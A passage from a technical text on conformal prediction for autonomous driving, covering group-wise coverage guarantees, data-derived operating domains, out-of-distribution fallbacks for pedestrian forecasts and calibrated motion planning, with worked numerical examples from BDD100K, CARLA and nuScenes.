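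*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) examines a weaker requirement. For driving, this might mean 90% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least 5% of the driving. Sets with 99.5% overall coverage meet this requirement, because the 1 − α/p bound gives 1 − 0.005/0.05 = 0.9. But 99.5% sets can be far larger than 90% sets, and the paper proves that no other method does substantially better.

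A guarantee for "every subgroup" is hard to meet because it must also hold for groups that nobody would name. Suppose the sets miss the truth on 1% of images. Those images and any other 4% make up a subgroup containing 5% of the images, with only 80% coverage. To guarantee 90% coverage for every subgroup of that size, overall misses must fall to 0.5%.

Naming the groups in advance removes this problem if the list is simple enough. A description such as "all images similar to this one" is too flexible. A colour image of BDD100K's size consists of about 2.8 million numbers, and if similarity means distance between pixel values, a theorem by Barber and colleagues rules out any real improvement with fewer than about 1.4 million calibration images.

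### Separate and overlapping groups

Vovk proves that when groups do not overlap, running split conformal prediction separately in each one gives coverage within every group, because the rank argument applies to the new case and the calibration cases from its own group. Engineers can therefore choose how much data to collect in each condition. The share of fog in the calibration set need not match its share on the road, as long as the foggy images resemble the fog that the car will meet. Vovk advises against letting a typical group fall below about 100 cases.

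A rainy night belongs to both the "rain" and "night" groups. Barber and colleagues suggest computing a margin for each named group and using the largest one that applies. This margin is valid but can be wider than necessary.

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, found a more economical method. Full conditional coverage is equivalent to the condition

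average of f(X) × (covered − (1 − α)) = 0 for every function f of the input X,

where "covered" is 1 if the set contains the truth and 0 if it does not. If f is always 1, the condition is just marginal coverage. If f is 1 at night and 0 by day, it is coverage at night. Since demanding this for every function is impossible, the engineer chooses a limited class of functions, such as one for each named group and all their weighted sums.

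The margin then becomes a sum as well, for example 1.0 metres plus 0.2 in rain plus 0.5 at night. For 90% coverage, the method chooses these terms to minimize a total penalty, which counts 0.9 for each metre a score lies above its margin and 0.1 for each metre a score lies below. Raising the rain term slightly lowers the penalty at a rate of 0.9 per metre for every rainy case above its margin and raises it at a rate of 0.1 per metre for every rainy case below. These effects balance at the minimum, so about 10% of rainy cases lie above their margins. The same holds for night cases.

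The fit also has to include the new case, whose true score is unknown. The method therefore fits the margin with each possible outcome in turn and keeps the outcomes whose score does not exceed that margin. Because the cases are exchangeable, a new rainy case is no more likely to have a score above its margin than any other rainy case.

For a list of m groups and n calibration cases, coverage in a group with share p is at least 1 − α and at most

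1 − α + m/((n + 1)p).

BDD100K labels each image with one of six kinds of weather, six kinds of scene and three times of day, for a total of 15 groups. With its 10,000 validation images, the last term is 0.4 percentage points for night and 2 points for rain. For fog, which appears in only 13 images, it is over 100 points. The guarantee still holds in fog, but the prediction sets may have to contain everything.

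Coverage for rain and for night does not ensure coverage for rainy nights. BDD100K's validation set has 738 rainy images, 286 of them at night. If coverage over all rain is 90%, about 74 of 738 such images could be misses, and all of those could be at night. Coverage on rainy nights could then be as low as 74%. An engineer who wants 90% coverage on rainy nights has to add "rainy night" to the list of conditions.

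The method's coverage guarantee therefore also holds for any mixture of the named groups. If a fleet moves from a city with fog on 5% of days to one with fog on 30%, the guarantee still applies, as long as the fog itself is no different.

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) proposes a rival method and criticizes this one for the size of its prediction sets and for requiring the class of functions to be specified in advance, which takes precise knowledge of the changes to expect. The second objection carries less weight for an operating domain, since a developer has to declare the domain in advance anyway.

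*Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) allows groups that depend on the outcome as well as the input, such as pedestrians at night, and bounds the coverage error for the particular calibration set used. The bound is very loose for small groups. For a group of 500 among 10,000 calibration cases and a 90% coverage target, one term of the bound is already 53 percentage points at 95% confidence. Calibrating on those 500 cases alone would give coverage with a standard deviation of only 1.3 points.

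*Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (Lee and Ren, 2025) limits an average of local miss rates that gives extra weight to high ones, such as the root mean square. If the ordinary average is 10%, up to a third of the driving could have a miss rate of 30% or more. If the root mean square is 10%, at most a ninth could. Limiting the root mean square makes large regions with high miss rates less likely but doesn't identify them, so it gives limited help in deciding which conditions to exclude.

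### How quickly the calibration data run out

Becker and colleagues counted BDD100K's images by weather and time of day. The table gives some of their counts for the validation set. It also gives 1/(n + 1), the lowest miss rate that split conformal prediction could guarantee on average with a finite margin.

| Condition | Images | Lowest miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clear night | 3,274 | 0.03% |
| Clear day | 1,764 | 0.06% |
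| Rainy day | 396 | 0.25% |
| Rainy night | 286 | 0.35% |
| Overcast night | 18 | 5.3% |
| Foggy night | 7 | 12.5% |
| Foggy day | 5 | 16.7% |

There are too few fog images to support even a 90% guarantee. Splitting the data by road type as well leaves fewer images in each group. About 7% of the night images are rainy, so if rain is as common on highways as elsewhere, the 1,007 highway images at night include about 73 with rain. The same estimate for residential streets is about 20. All combinations of weather, scene and time make 108 groups with an average of 93 images each, which is below Vovk's 100.

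Even fewer images are available for a guarantee about pedestrians. The 1,007 highway images at night contain only 94 people in total, so at most 94 images can be used to calibrate a limit on missed pedestrians. The images are also not fully independent. Each comes from a different video, but Becker and colleagues treat images whose file names begin the same way as one unit, which can contain up to 48 images.

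Ordinary driving produces few images of rare conditions. At BDD100K's rate of seven foggy-night images per 10,000, collecting the 999 needed for a 99.9% guarantee would take about 1.4 million images, so a team that needs fog has to seek it out deliberately.

The other way to get enough data is to merge conditions in which the detector behaves similarly. Becker and colleagues measured how far a small detector's hit and false-alarm rates moved from their clear-day values. For vehicles, rain, snow and cloud in daytime shifted them by 0.41 to 0.50 on their scale, close to the 0.44 they attribute to chance. Night shifted them by 1.77 to 2.36, whatever the weather. Daytime highways differed from city streets by 1.14.

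For this detector, it therefore makes more sense to set separate thresholds by light and road type than by daytime weather. But the overall result does not hold for the vehicles that appear largest, which are mostly the closest. For them, daytime rain and snow produced shifts of 0.93 and 0.95, compared with 0.82 for chance. Merging rainy and clear days might hide a problem with the vehicles that the car most needs to see.

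### Groups for a vehicle with failing steering

The same approach works for other parts of a driving system. In *Equalized Coverage in Motion Control Performance Prediction for Self-Adaptive Road Vehicles*, Reuter, Schubert and colleagues (2026) predict how far a vehicle with degraded steering or drive motors will stray sideways from its planned path. They simulated a research vehicle with four independently steered wheels on 222 stretches of a ring road in Braunschweig, Germany. They combined each stretch with 15 manoeuvres and 10 sets of faults, for a total of 33,300 runs.

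A neural network estimates an interval for the largest deviation, and calibration on 4,000 runs then adjusts it to reach 90% coverage. The grouped version trains the network on all the training runs but calibrates the interval separately for nearly straight lanes and more curved ones, divided at a curve radius of about 330 metres.

| Calibration | All test runs | Nearly straight | More curved |
|---|---|---|---|
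| Pooled | 90.8% | 94.3% | 84.8% |
| By group | 90.6% | 90.5% | 90.8% |

Pooled calibration gave intervals that were too wide on straight roads and too narrow in bends. Calibrating the two separately corrected both errors and barely changed the overall figure.

The predictions can be used to limit which manoeuvres a damaged vehicle attempts. In one example, a badly degraded vehicle on a straight road has to change lanes around an obstacle at 50 km/h. The upper limit on its deviation is 0.56 metres for a lane change with a sideways acceleration of up to 4 m/s², and 0.87 metres for one at 4.5 m/s². With about 0.75 metres of free space on each side, the vehicle can attempt the gentler manoeuvre but not the sharper one. If every option fails this check, the vehicle stops in its lane.

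The groups are based on road curvature, however, not on the faults. Reuter and colleagues looked for variables associated with uneven prediction errors, and in one statistical test, having at least two actuator values at 10% or less of normal scored far higher than curvature (2,685 against 370). They chose curvature because it came first on two other measures and gave the best results. Coverage could still be poor for the most badly damaged vehicles, and the researchers do not report coverage by severity.

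They also used the test runs to select the network, keeping only candidates whose coverage was within one point of the target, which partly explains why the overall figures are so close to 90%. The 9.5-point gap between straight and curved roads is too large to explain this way. Reuter and colleagues caution that the predictor's reliability on real roads is untested, since all the data come from a simulator.

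### A domain as a list of groups

These results suggest that an operating domain could be defined as a list of named conditions, each with its own threshold and its own evidence that the system keeps both misses and false alarms within limits. Without a limit on false alarms, the BDD100K night conditions would qualify with 117 false alarms per image. The car must also be able to recognize each condition, which was the difficulty with closed freeway lanes.

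A longer list of conditions needs more data. Suppose an engineer wants 99.9% confidence that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000 in every one of the 108 combinations of weather, scene and time. Dividing the permitted failure probability of 0.001 by 108 raises the number of error-free cases needed per combination only modestly, from 6,905 to about 11,600. But the total across all combinations is 1.25 million cases, most of them in conditions that seldom occur.

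Engineers also have to fix the groups before they look at the calibration results. If 20 conditions all slightly exceed the limit and the test wrongly passes such a condition 5% of the time, on average one of them will get onto the list. Redrawing a group has a similar effect. An engineer who finds that most misses in fog occurred at a visibility below 80 metres might redefine the group as "fog with visibility above 80 metres". That may well be a better boundary, but the new group will look safer on the remaining images than it is, because the engineer chose the boundary to exclude most of the misses. The new group has to be tested on fresh images before it is added to the list.

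## Drawing the boundary from recorded conditions, and which error it controls

A list of named conditions lumps thin and thick fog together and omits any condition nobody thought to name. One can instead describe each moment of driving by measured quantities, such as visibility, sun angle and speed, and draw a boundary around the combinations in which the vehicle may operate.

The boundary can exclude conditions in which the system works, which causes needless fallbacks, or admit conditions in which it fails. A conformal threshold limits only one of these errors, and which one depends on whether engineers calibrate it on normal or unsafe cases.

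### A domain built from kernels

*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) derives an operating domain from records of past operation. The method, developed at the German Aerospace Center, puts a smooth bump called a kernel on each recorded condition.

1. Set some of the normal records aside for calibration, and merge near-duplicates among the rest.
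2. Put a kernel on each remaining record. Its value is 1 at the record itself and falls towards 0 with distance.
3. Combine the kernels into a membership score between 0 and 1.
4. If some recorded conditions are known to lie outside the domain, shrink the kernels near them until their scores are low enough.
5. Use the calibration records to choose a threshold. A new condition is inside the domain if its score reaches the threshold.

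For a single measured quantity x, the kernel on a recorded value xᵢ with width wᵢ is

kernel i = exp(−(x − xᵢ)² / (2wᵢ²)),

and the membership score is

score = 1 − (1 − kernel 1) × (1 − kernel 2) × … × (1 − kernel N).

Suppose a fleet has recorded visibilities of 200 and 220 metres, and the kernel centred on each has a width of 10 metres. At 210 metres each kernel is 0.61, so the score is 1 − 0.39² = 0.85. At 240 metres the kernel centred on 220 is 0.14 and the one centred on 200 is almost zero, so the score is 0.14.

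Each kernel's width depends on the spacing of the records. Where records are dense, a kernel can be as wide as √(ln N) times the median distance between a record and its nearest neighbour, or about 2.6 times that distance for 1,000 records. Isolated records get much narrower kernels. With one measured quantity, a record whose nearest neighbour is five times the median distance away gets a kernel only about a fifth of the median distance wide. A single drive in heavy snow therefore adds only a tiny, separate region to the domain.

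The method also merges duplicates for this reason. A car waiting at a red light records nearly the same condition hundreds of times. Without merging, these records would make the typical gap look much smaller than it is and change the width of every kernel.

In step 4, the method finds the outside record with the highest score, shrinks the kernel that contributes most to that score, and repeats until every outside record scores below a chosen limit. Christensen and colleagues prove that this process always ends. But it guarantees low scores only at the outside records, so the domain may still include a dangerous condition that nobody has recorded.

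### The false exclusion rate

The threshold comes from the same rank argument as a conformal margin, except that low scores are now the unusual ones. It limits the false exclusion rate, which is the probability that a new record from the same population scores below the threshold and is ruled outside the domain. With 999 calibration records, setting the threshold at the 100th smallest score keeps this rate at or below 10%.

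The threshold needs to be calibrated rather than guessed, because the score is not the probability that a condition belongs to the domain. In one artificial example with five measured quantities, a threshold of 0.5 admitted 86% of the points outside the true domain. With calibrated thresholds, the measured false exclusion rate in the artificial examples was between 9.9% and 10.4%, against a budget of 10%. These thresholds also excluded at least 93.6% of the points outside the domain, but no guarantee covers that figure.

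Like marginal coverage, the false exclusion rate is an average. If snow makes up 2% of the calibration records, excluding all of it adds at most 2 percentage points to the rate, well within a 10% limit. The method is also more likely to exclude rare conditions than common ones, because isolated records have narrow kernels. That bias is reasonable for a safety method, but an operator should not expect a 10% false exclusion rate to apply equally to each kind of weather.

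### The aircraft test

Christensen and colleagues tested the method on two experimental systems that help aircraft avoid collisions, one by climbing or descending and the other by turning. The inputs include the distance to the other aircraft, the time until the two are closest and the system's previous instruction. Each system has a known domain, defined by a range for each input.

They built one domain from 622,110 recorded states of the vertical system and another from 385,925 states of the horizontal one. They tested each domain on a million conditions, half drawn evenly from slightly enlarged ranges and half from near the recorded states. Precision is the share of admitted conditions that belong to the known domain, and recall is the share of conditions in the known domain that the method admits.

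| At a 10% exclusion budget | Vertical system | Horizontal system |
|---|---|---|
| Test conditions inside the known domain | 78.9% | 73.8% |
| Precision | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |
| Recall | 0.592 | 0.461 |

The method left out 41% of the known domain for the vertical system and 54% for the horizontal one, despite a false exclusion budget of 10%. The budget applies to new conditions like those on record, whereas recall is measured over the whole known domain, including large parts that the recorded aircraft never visited. Loosening the threshold to the lowest value tested still gave a recall of only 0.633 for the vertical system and 0.655 for the horizontal one. A car fleet with records only from dry autumn days would have the same problem. Its false exclusion rate could be exactly 10% for dry autumn days while the domain drawn from its records contained no winter conditions.

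The high precision is easy to over-interpret, because "outside" here means beyond the written ranges, not dangerous. The known domain is just a set of ranges, so an engineer could have written it down exactly without kernels.

A second experiment is more informative because the domain had a hole in it. Christensen and colleagues defined the vertical system's domain to exclude states in which the aircraft were within 300 feet of each other vertically and at most 8 seconds from their closest approach. They compared the kernels with the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the normal records. The hull wrongly admitted 54.7% of test conditions from the forbidden region, while the kernels admitted 4.2%. Supplying the forbidden records as outside points reduced the kernels' rate to 0.55%. Written ranges for each quantity would have filled in the hole too, so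 a boundary drawn from data is useful for a domain like this.

Adapting the method to cars would require handling quantities that wrap around. In the horizontal test, the kernels treat bearings of 179° and −179° as far apart, although they differ by only 2°. Clock times just before and after midnight would have the same problem.

### Dense data and safe operation

The method's main limitation, which Christensen and colleagues acknowledge, is that the region shows where data are dense rather than where operation is safe. It includes recorded conditions even if they are unsafe, and leaves out safe conditions that were not recorded. If a fleet has passed a school at dusk 10,000 times and its detector misses a third of the children there, those conditions still get a very high membership score, because the calculation does not use the detector's errors.

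Counting a record as normal if the model performed well, and as an outside point otherwise, does not solve the problem, because one good result does not show that a condition is safe. A detector that fails once in 100 passes under nearly the same conditions produces 99 normal records for each outside point. Shrinking the kernels around that point would exclude only a tiny region, although the failure rate may be just as high all around it. Kernels can describe which conditions the fleet has encountered, but an error rate for those conditions still has to come from labelled cases and a bound of the kind discussed earlier.

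Christensen and colleagues also did not test what happens when conditions change after the records are made or when some records are mislabeled. They describe the resulting domain as one piece of evidence in a broader safety case.

### Flagging unusual pedestrians

Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager (2024) use a similar threshold in *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* to decide when a car should stop relying on its pedestrian forecasts. Their system, SODA-MPC, plans the car's path a few seconds ahead, drives the first part, then plans again.

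Ten small neural networks each forecast the pedestrian's next position. The score is the variance of their forecasts in the direction where they disagree most. The planner uses the average forecast while the score is below the threshold, and avoids every place the pedestrian could reach at up to 4.5 metres per second when the score is above it. This worst-case fallback would be too cautious for ordinary use, because a car that always used it never reached its destination in the tests.

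The threshold is the 97th smallest of 100 scores, taken from one random moment in each of 100 recorded crossings. A new normal moment exceeds it with probability 4/101, or about 4%. With only 100 calibration moments, the false alarm rate varies around that value from one calibration sample to another, with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points.

In simulations based on ten other recorded crossings, the system flagged 12 of 270 normal moments, or 4.4%. Contreras and colleagues then made the pedestrian turn and run straight at the car, and the system flagged 210 of 230 moments after the turn, or 91.3%. The car avoided a collision every time, but a planner that only puts a calibrated margin around its forecasts did not.

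The guarantee covers the 4.4% but not the 91.3%, as Contreras and colleagues acknowledge. The 91.3% is a detection rate measured for one extreme kind of behaviour. If a pedestrian did something strange but all ten networks still agreed, the fallback would not trigger, however wrong the networks were. Even with the running pedestrian, the system failed to detect the behaviour at the first two checks after every turn, a delay of about half a second. A car at the simulation's starting speed of 10 metres per second travels about 5 metres in that time.

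Another problem is that the 100 calibration moments come from the same crossings that trained the networks, with only the chosen moment removed. Each input contains 14 consecutive positions, so a calibration input overlaps almost completely with its neighbours in the training data. The networks may therefore disagree less about these moments than about a new pedestrian, which would make the threshold too low and cause extra false alarms. The measured 4.4% suggests that the effect is small, but ten crossings are a small sample.

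Contreras and colleagues avoided this in a second test, on the nuScenes collection of recorded drives, by setting aside 100 whole scenes for calibration. They flagged a pedestrian as abnormal if any moment of the trajectory exceeded the threshold. They set the threshold for a false-alarm rate of about 4% per moment, and it flagged 13.9% of 6,230 normal pedestrians. If false alarms were independent between moments, a pedestrian in view for 41 moments would have an 81% chance of at least one, so the alarms must cluster strongly. Limiting the false-alarm rate per pedestrian requires calibrating on each pedestrian's highest score, as with whole drives.

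### Calibrating on unsafe cases

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, bound the rate of missed warnings. Their driver-warning system forecasts the paths of nearby road users and computes how close they will come to the car. A case counts as unsafe if the actual distance later falls below a set limit, whatever the forecast was.

Calibration uses only the unsafe cases. Suppose there are 39 of them and the engineer wants to miss at most 5%. The threshold is then the 38th smallest of their predicted distances, and the system warns whenever a new predicted distance is at or below this threshold. A new unsafe case has a probability of 2/40, or 5%, of exceeding the threshold and being missed. A 5% limit requires at least 19 unsafe cases, and Luo and colleagues find that about 30 are enough to keep false alarms reasonably low.

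The calculation doesn't use normal cases, so the engineer can seek out dangerous situations and include far more of them than ordinary driving would produce. The guarantee still holds as long as the unsafe cases included are typical unsafe cases.

On nuScenes, with 50 to 70 unsafe cases for calibration, the miss rate stayed within the limit and the false alarm rate was well below 1%, though the unsafe cases were close approaches, not crashes. In a test on a robot that picks up objects, the false alarm rate depended heavily on the score. With a trained network's estimate of success as the score, a 5% miss limit caused false alarms on 11% of good grasps. When Luo and colleagues replaced the estimate with random numbers, the miss rate still stayed within its limit, but false alarms rose to between 90% and 95% of good grasps.

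The 5% miss rate is an average over calibration sets. Luo and colleagues argue that this average is good enough for an individual driver, who will rarely meet more than one such danger, but less reassuring for a company with a large fleet, whose cars may all fail in the same situation. They also argue that a high-confidence guarantee for the threshold in use would need far more data, because the number of unsafe cases required grows with the square of 1/(miss rate). For a 5% miss rate and 95% confidence, their formula gives about 600 cases.

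That comparison overstates the data needed because its formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which is loose when the error rate is small. With the binomial calculation used earlier for rare failures, setting the threshold at the largest predicted distance requires only 59 unsafe cases, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. The stronger guarantee takes about three times the minimum of 19 cases, rather than thirty. The extra data is well worth collecting for a fleet that will use one threshold for months.

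Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, calibrate on failures without a predefined danger score. A person watches a flying robot, possibly in simulation, and stops each run that becomes unsafe. The suspected unsafe region includes every state within a certain distance of a recorded failure, and conformal calibration sets that distance so that the region contains a chosen share of future failures, such as 90%. The kernel method instead draws its region around normal records.

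The guarantee applies to the controller that the person watched. Feldman and colleagues also make the robot safer by switching it to a backup mode when its planned path would enter the region. But once the robot avoids most of its old failures, the remaining failures come from a different population, and the original miss rate no longer applies to them.

### One score, two thresholds

A made-up example shows which errors each kind of calibration does not limit. Suppose a danger score averages 0 in normal driving and 3 when a pedestrian steps out between parked cars, which engineers have recorded many times. It averages only 1 when a cyclist falls in front of the car, which they have never recorded. Scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the car falls back when the score exceeds a threshold. The table shows the results of a 5% limit with plenty of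 calibration data, both for this score and for a random number used as the score.

| Calibrated on | Score | False alarms | Pedestrian cases missed | Cyclist cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal driving | danger score | 5% (guaranteed) | 9% | 74% |
| Normal driving | random number | 5% (guaranteed) | 95% | 95% |
| Pedestrian cases | danger score | 9% | 5% (guaranteed) | 64% |
| Pedestrian cases | random number | 95% | 5% (guaranteed) | 5% |

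The two thresholds calibrated on normal driving have the same guarantee, but one misses 9% of the pedestrian cases and the other misses 95%. Nothing in the normal data distinguishes them. Calibrating on pedestrian cases fixes this for pedestrians but leaves 64% of the falling cyclists undetected, because the cyclist cases are not exchangeable with the calibration cases. The random score catches the cyclists only because it raises an alarm almost all the time.

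An engineer with both kinds of data can calibrate both thresholds and check whether they are compatible. In this example, limiting false alarms to 5% requires a threshold of at least 1.64, while limiting missed pedestrian cases to 5% requires one of at most 1.36, so no threshold meets both limits. With 10% limits, any threshold between 1.28 and 1.72 works. If the limits are incompatible, the engineer needs a better score or looser limits, because more calibration data will not help. The selective risk of an abstention rule differs from both of these error rates because it also depends on how common the dangerous cases are among accepted inputs.

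The requirement that future failures resemble past ones is hard to meet when engineers keep improving the system, because they fix the failures they know about and the next ones tend to be different. For example, Waymo's road-work incidents in May 2026 differed from those in April, so a warning threshold calibrated only on the April incidents would have had no guarantee for the May ones.

### Learning a monitor from simulated failures

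A simulator can supply failures that would be rare or dangerous on the road. Engineers run the whole driving system under many simulated conditions and label each run by whether it met a requirement, such as staying in the lane. They then train a monitor to predict from recent observations whether the vehicle is about to leave the conditions in which it meets that requirement. The driving system can be a black box, since the engineers only need to see how each run turns out.

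The monitor may use only what the car can observe. A simulator's data includes the exact position of a hidden pedestrian, for example, but a car on the road could not apply a boundary that depended on that position. Engineers improve the monitor by finding counterexamples, which are runs where its prediction was wrong, and retraining it with those runs added to the training data.

Unlike the kernel method, this defines the domain by performance. But the counterexamples cannot provide an error rate, because the search picked them for being difficult. Estimating that rate requires fresh runs drawn independently from a stated mix of conditions. If the monitor flags all 59 of 59 failures in those runs, the binomial bound shows with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 5% of failures in that mix. This figure applies to the road only if the simulator reproduces both the kinds of failure and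 how often each occurs.

### Where perception error changes slowly

Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, define a region by the size of the perception error. They consider a vehicle that estimates its position from a camera image. The error is known at recorded positions, and they assume that within a radius r of each one it changes by at most S metres for every metre the vehicle moves away. A position is then in the safe region if, for some recorded position within that radius,

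(error at the recorded position) + S × (distance from it) ≤ (largest acceptable error).

If the recorded error is 0.1 metres, S is 0.2 and the largest acceptable error is 0.5 metres, the region extends 2 metres from the recorded position, provided r is at least that large. The bound holds at every position in the region, not just on average. There is no miss rate or exclusion budget, because the guarantee rests on the assumption about S rather than on probability.

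The weak point is finding S. Dean and colleagues sample positions densely around each recorded one, take the steepest change in error that they observe, and add a safety margin for what may happen between samples. In the example, suppose the steepest observed slope is 0.2, no point is more than 5 centimetres from a sample, and the true steepest slope occurs at least half a metre from the recorded position. Suppose also that the error cannot change by more than 1 metre per metre between any two nearby points. Their formula then gives

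S ≤ 0.2 × (1 + 0.05/0.5) + 1 × 0.05/0.5 = 0.32,

which shrinks the region from 2 metres to 1.25. The last two suppositions cannot be checked from the samples alone. A low sun that enters the picture at one particular position could make the error jump between two samples that both look fine.

The region is also of little use if the car does not stay in it. A perception error pushes the car off its path, which takes it further from the recorded positions, where the error may be larger still. Dean and colleagues therefore measure how far the controller lets the car drift for each metre of perception error. If that number is G, the planned path stays within D of the recorded positions, and the recorded errors are at most R, the perception error can never exceed

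(S × D + R) / (1 − S × G),

as long as S × G is below 1 and the resulting drift stays within the radius r. (The published theorem leaves out the S in front of D, but the steps of its proof give this version.) With S = 0.3, G = 2, D = 0.5 metres and R = 0.1 metres, the error stays below 0.63 metres and the car within 1.75 metres of the recorded positions. If S were 0.5, S × G would equal 1 and there would be no bound at all. A controller that reacts less strongly to each position estimate can therefore make the same camera system safe to use, usually at the cost of following the path less closely.

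The test used dashboard images from the driving simulator CARLA and a neural network trained on about 30,000 images from around a single route. Controllers designed to satisfy the condition stayed close to the training data, while standard controllers drifted away from it until perception failed.

The proof assumes that the vehicle's motion follows known linear equations, which is only approximately true of a car. It also assumes that the image depends only on the vehicle's own state, apart from small disturbances such as pixel noise that barely affect the position estimate. On a real road, rain, light and other traffic also change the image. These could in principle be added to the state, but the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of quantities. With ten steps per quantity, two quantities take about 100 samples around each recorded point, and six take a million.

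## Planning around pedestrians with calibrated motion forecasts

A car has to decide how much room to leave each pedestrian, even inside its operating domain. Split conformal prediction gives a radius around one forecast position, but a path past several people depends on many forecasts. The planner therefore needs a probability that all the forecasts hold at once.

### A circle for every future step

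Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, built such a planner. It works as follows.

1. Record many scenes, each with the full paths of all its pedestrians. Train a forecasting network on some and keep others for calibration.
2. For each planning time and each future step, compute the network's error in every calibration scene. If a scene has several pedestrians, use the largest of their errors.
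3. Take the conformal margin of these errors as the radius for that step.
4. While driving, forecast every pedestrian's path and draw a circle with the right radius around each future position.
5. Find the cheapest path that keeps a fixed safety distance from every circle over the next few seconds. Drive its first step, then return to step 4.

The guarantee for the whole drive comes from adding up the circles' miss probabilities with a union bound, as the Bonferroni correction does for box edges. To keep the total below 5% over 20 steps, each circle can have a miss probability of only 0.25%, or 99.75% coverage. A finite radius at that level requires at least 399 calibration scenes, compared with 19 for a single circle at 95%.

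Because the car replans after every step, the proof uses only the circles one step ahead. The circles further ahead still help keep the car out of places where it would soon have no safe path left.

Lindemann and colleagues first tested the method with three simulated pedestrians, using 2,000 calibration scenes, 20 steps of an eighth of a second, and a coverage target of 95%. The radius for each step was therefore the fifth largest of 2,000 errors. The pedestrians stayed inside the circles drawn at the start for all 20 steps in 498 of 500 test scenes, or 99.6%. As with box edges, the bound is too cautious because misses occur together. A pedestrian who turns unexpectedly is likely to be outside several successive circles.

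### One score for the whole path

A less wasteful method gives each calibration scene a single score:

score = largest value, over all steps, of (error at the step) / (typical error at that step).

The typical error at each step comes from data outside the calibration set. A path's score is the largest ratio of actual error to typical error across its steps. If C is the conformal margin of these scores, the circle at each step has a radius of C times the typical error. The score is at most C exactly when every circle contains the pedestrian's actual position, so 95% coverage for the score gives 95% coverage for the whole path.

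Suppose the typical errors are 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 metres at one, two and three seconds. A scene with errors of 0.3, 0.6 and 1.1 metres has scaled errors of 1.5, 1.2 and 1.1, so its score is 1.5. If C is 2, the radii are 0.4, 1 and 2 metres. Without scaling, the largest error would nearly always be the one at three seconds, and all the circles would have a radius of about 2 metres. The car would then have to stay far away from positions the network forecasts quite accurately.

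With 2,000 calibration scenes, C is the 1,901st smallest score, so 99 of them have at least one miss. Under the union bound, only four errors exceed the radius at each step, so at most 80 scenes have a miss, and far fewer if the misses occur repeatedly in the same scenes. Using a single score also reduces the minimum number of calibration scenes from 399 to 19. Badly chosen typical errors make some circles larger than necessary, but the guarantee still holds.

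The scale can also vary from scene to scene. In *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction*, Chugh and Dorn (2026) forecast German highway traffic five seconds ahead with networks that predict an uncertainty ellipse for each future position. Calibration then enlarges or shrinks the ellipses. With 685 calibration samples and a 95% target, coverage was 95.4% for one network design and 95.7% for another.

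These figures apply to one future moment at a time, because Chugh and Dorn calibrate each moment separately. If the forecast has a position for each of the recording's 25 frames per second, five seconds contain 125 moments. Covering the whole path with 95% probability using the union bound would then require at least 2,499 calibration samples. The existing 685 samples would be enough if the calibration used each vehicle's largest scaled error instead.

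### The simulated crossing

Lindemann and colleagues' main test took place at an intersection in CARLA, where four pedestrians walked between random points at random speeds. Each run lasted 30 seconds, or 60 steps. The planner updated twice a second and looked five seconds ahead. The researchers trained the network on 1,000 runs, calibrated on 1,500 and tested on 100.

In one of the 100 test runs, the car came closer to a pedestrian than the safety distance allowed. The circles predicted one step ahead contained the pedestrians 99.985% of the time, against a target of 99.83%. At 95% confidence, one violation in 100 runs is compatible with a true violation rate of up to 4.7%, so the test only just supports the claim that the rate is below 5%.

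The theorem does not cover the planner as they tested it, so the evidence for its safety is the 100 test runs. First, they divided the 5% by 30 steps instead of 60, because they had few calibration runs. This made the radius the second largest of 1,500 errors, which a new error exceeds with probability 2/1,501, so the union bound over 60 steps gives 8%. Using the largest error as the radius would have kept the bound within 5% for all 60 steps with the same 1,500 runs. Second, they found that the radius for a given look-ahead time was similar throughout the run, and used the smallest value. Using the largest would have preserved the guarantee. Third, they allowed the planner to break the distance limit with a penalty, because CARLA's car did not move exactly as the planner's model predicted.

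### When no path is left

The theorem also assumes that the planner finds a path at every step, but large circles can block every path. Suppose the car has to pass between two people whose forecast positions are 5 metres apart, and its centre must stay at least 1.5 metres from anyone. If each forecast has a circle of radius C around it, the gap is wide enough only if 2 × (1.5 + C) is at most 5 metres, so C can be at most 1 metre. If 95% coverage requires a radius of 0.8 metres and 99.75% coverage requires 1.3 metres, the car can pass at 95% coverage but not at 99.75%.

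Planning further ahead makes this worse because the circles grow with time. In CARLA, no single plan for the whole drive could satisfy the constraints. But a planner that plans only a second ahead may steer the car into a position with no way out.

When a car has no safe path, it needs its fallback, usually braking. A car travelling at 10 metres per second that brakes at 5 m/s² takes two seconds and 10 metres to stop. Lindemann and colleagues do not provide a stopping rule. One solution is to accept only plans that end with the car at rest, so that if the planner finds no new path at the next step, the car can follow the rest of the old plan to a stop. The guarantee then has to include the old plan's later circles. The single-score method can do this by taking the largest scaled error over all planning times and all look-ahead steps.

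The 5% limit on misses applies to all drives, including those with a fallback stop. If the car completes 60% of its drives without a fallback, up to 5%/0.6 = 8.3% of those drives could contain a miss. Abstention weakens coverage on accepted inputs for the same reason.

Liang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction*, accept lower confidence at later steps so that the planner can still find a path. The union bound adds up the miss probabilities of all the steps, so with 50 steps, the horizon in one of their simulations, those probabilities must average less than 2% for the bound to guarantee anything. Their theorem treats the confidence levels as fixed, but their graph-based planner chooses them to suit the scene. If the planner accepts lower confidence mainly in crowded scenes, where forecasts may be worst, actual coverage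 could be lower than the bound implies.

### From frames to hours

Lindemann and colleagues count each 30-second run as one calibration case, which avoids the problem of near-identical frames. How far a count of frames would overstate the sample depends on their correlation. If each of m drives supplies k frames, and the errors of any two frames from the same drive have a correlation of ρ, the frames are worth about

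m × k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

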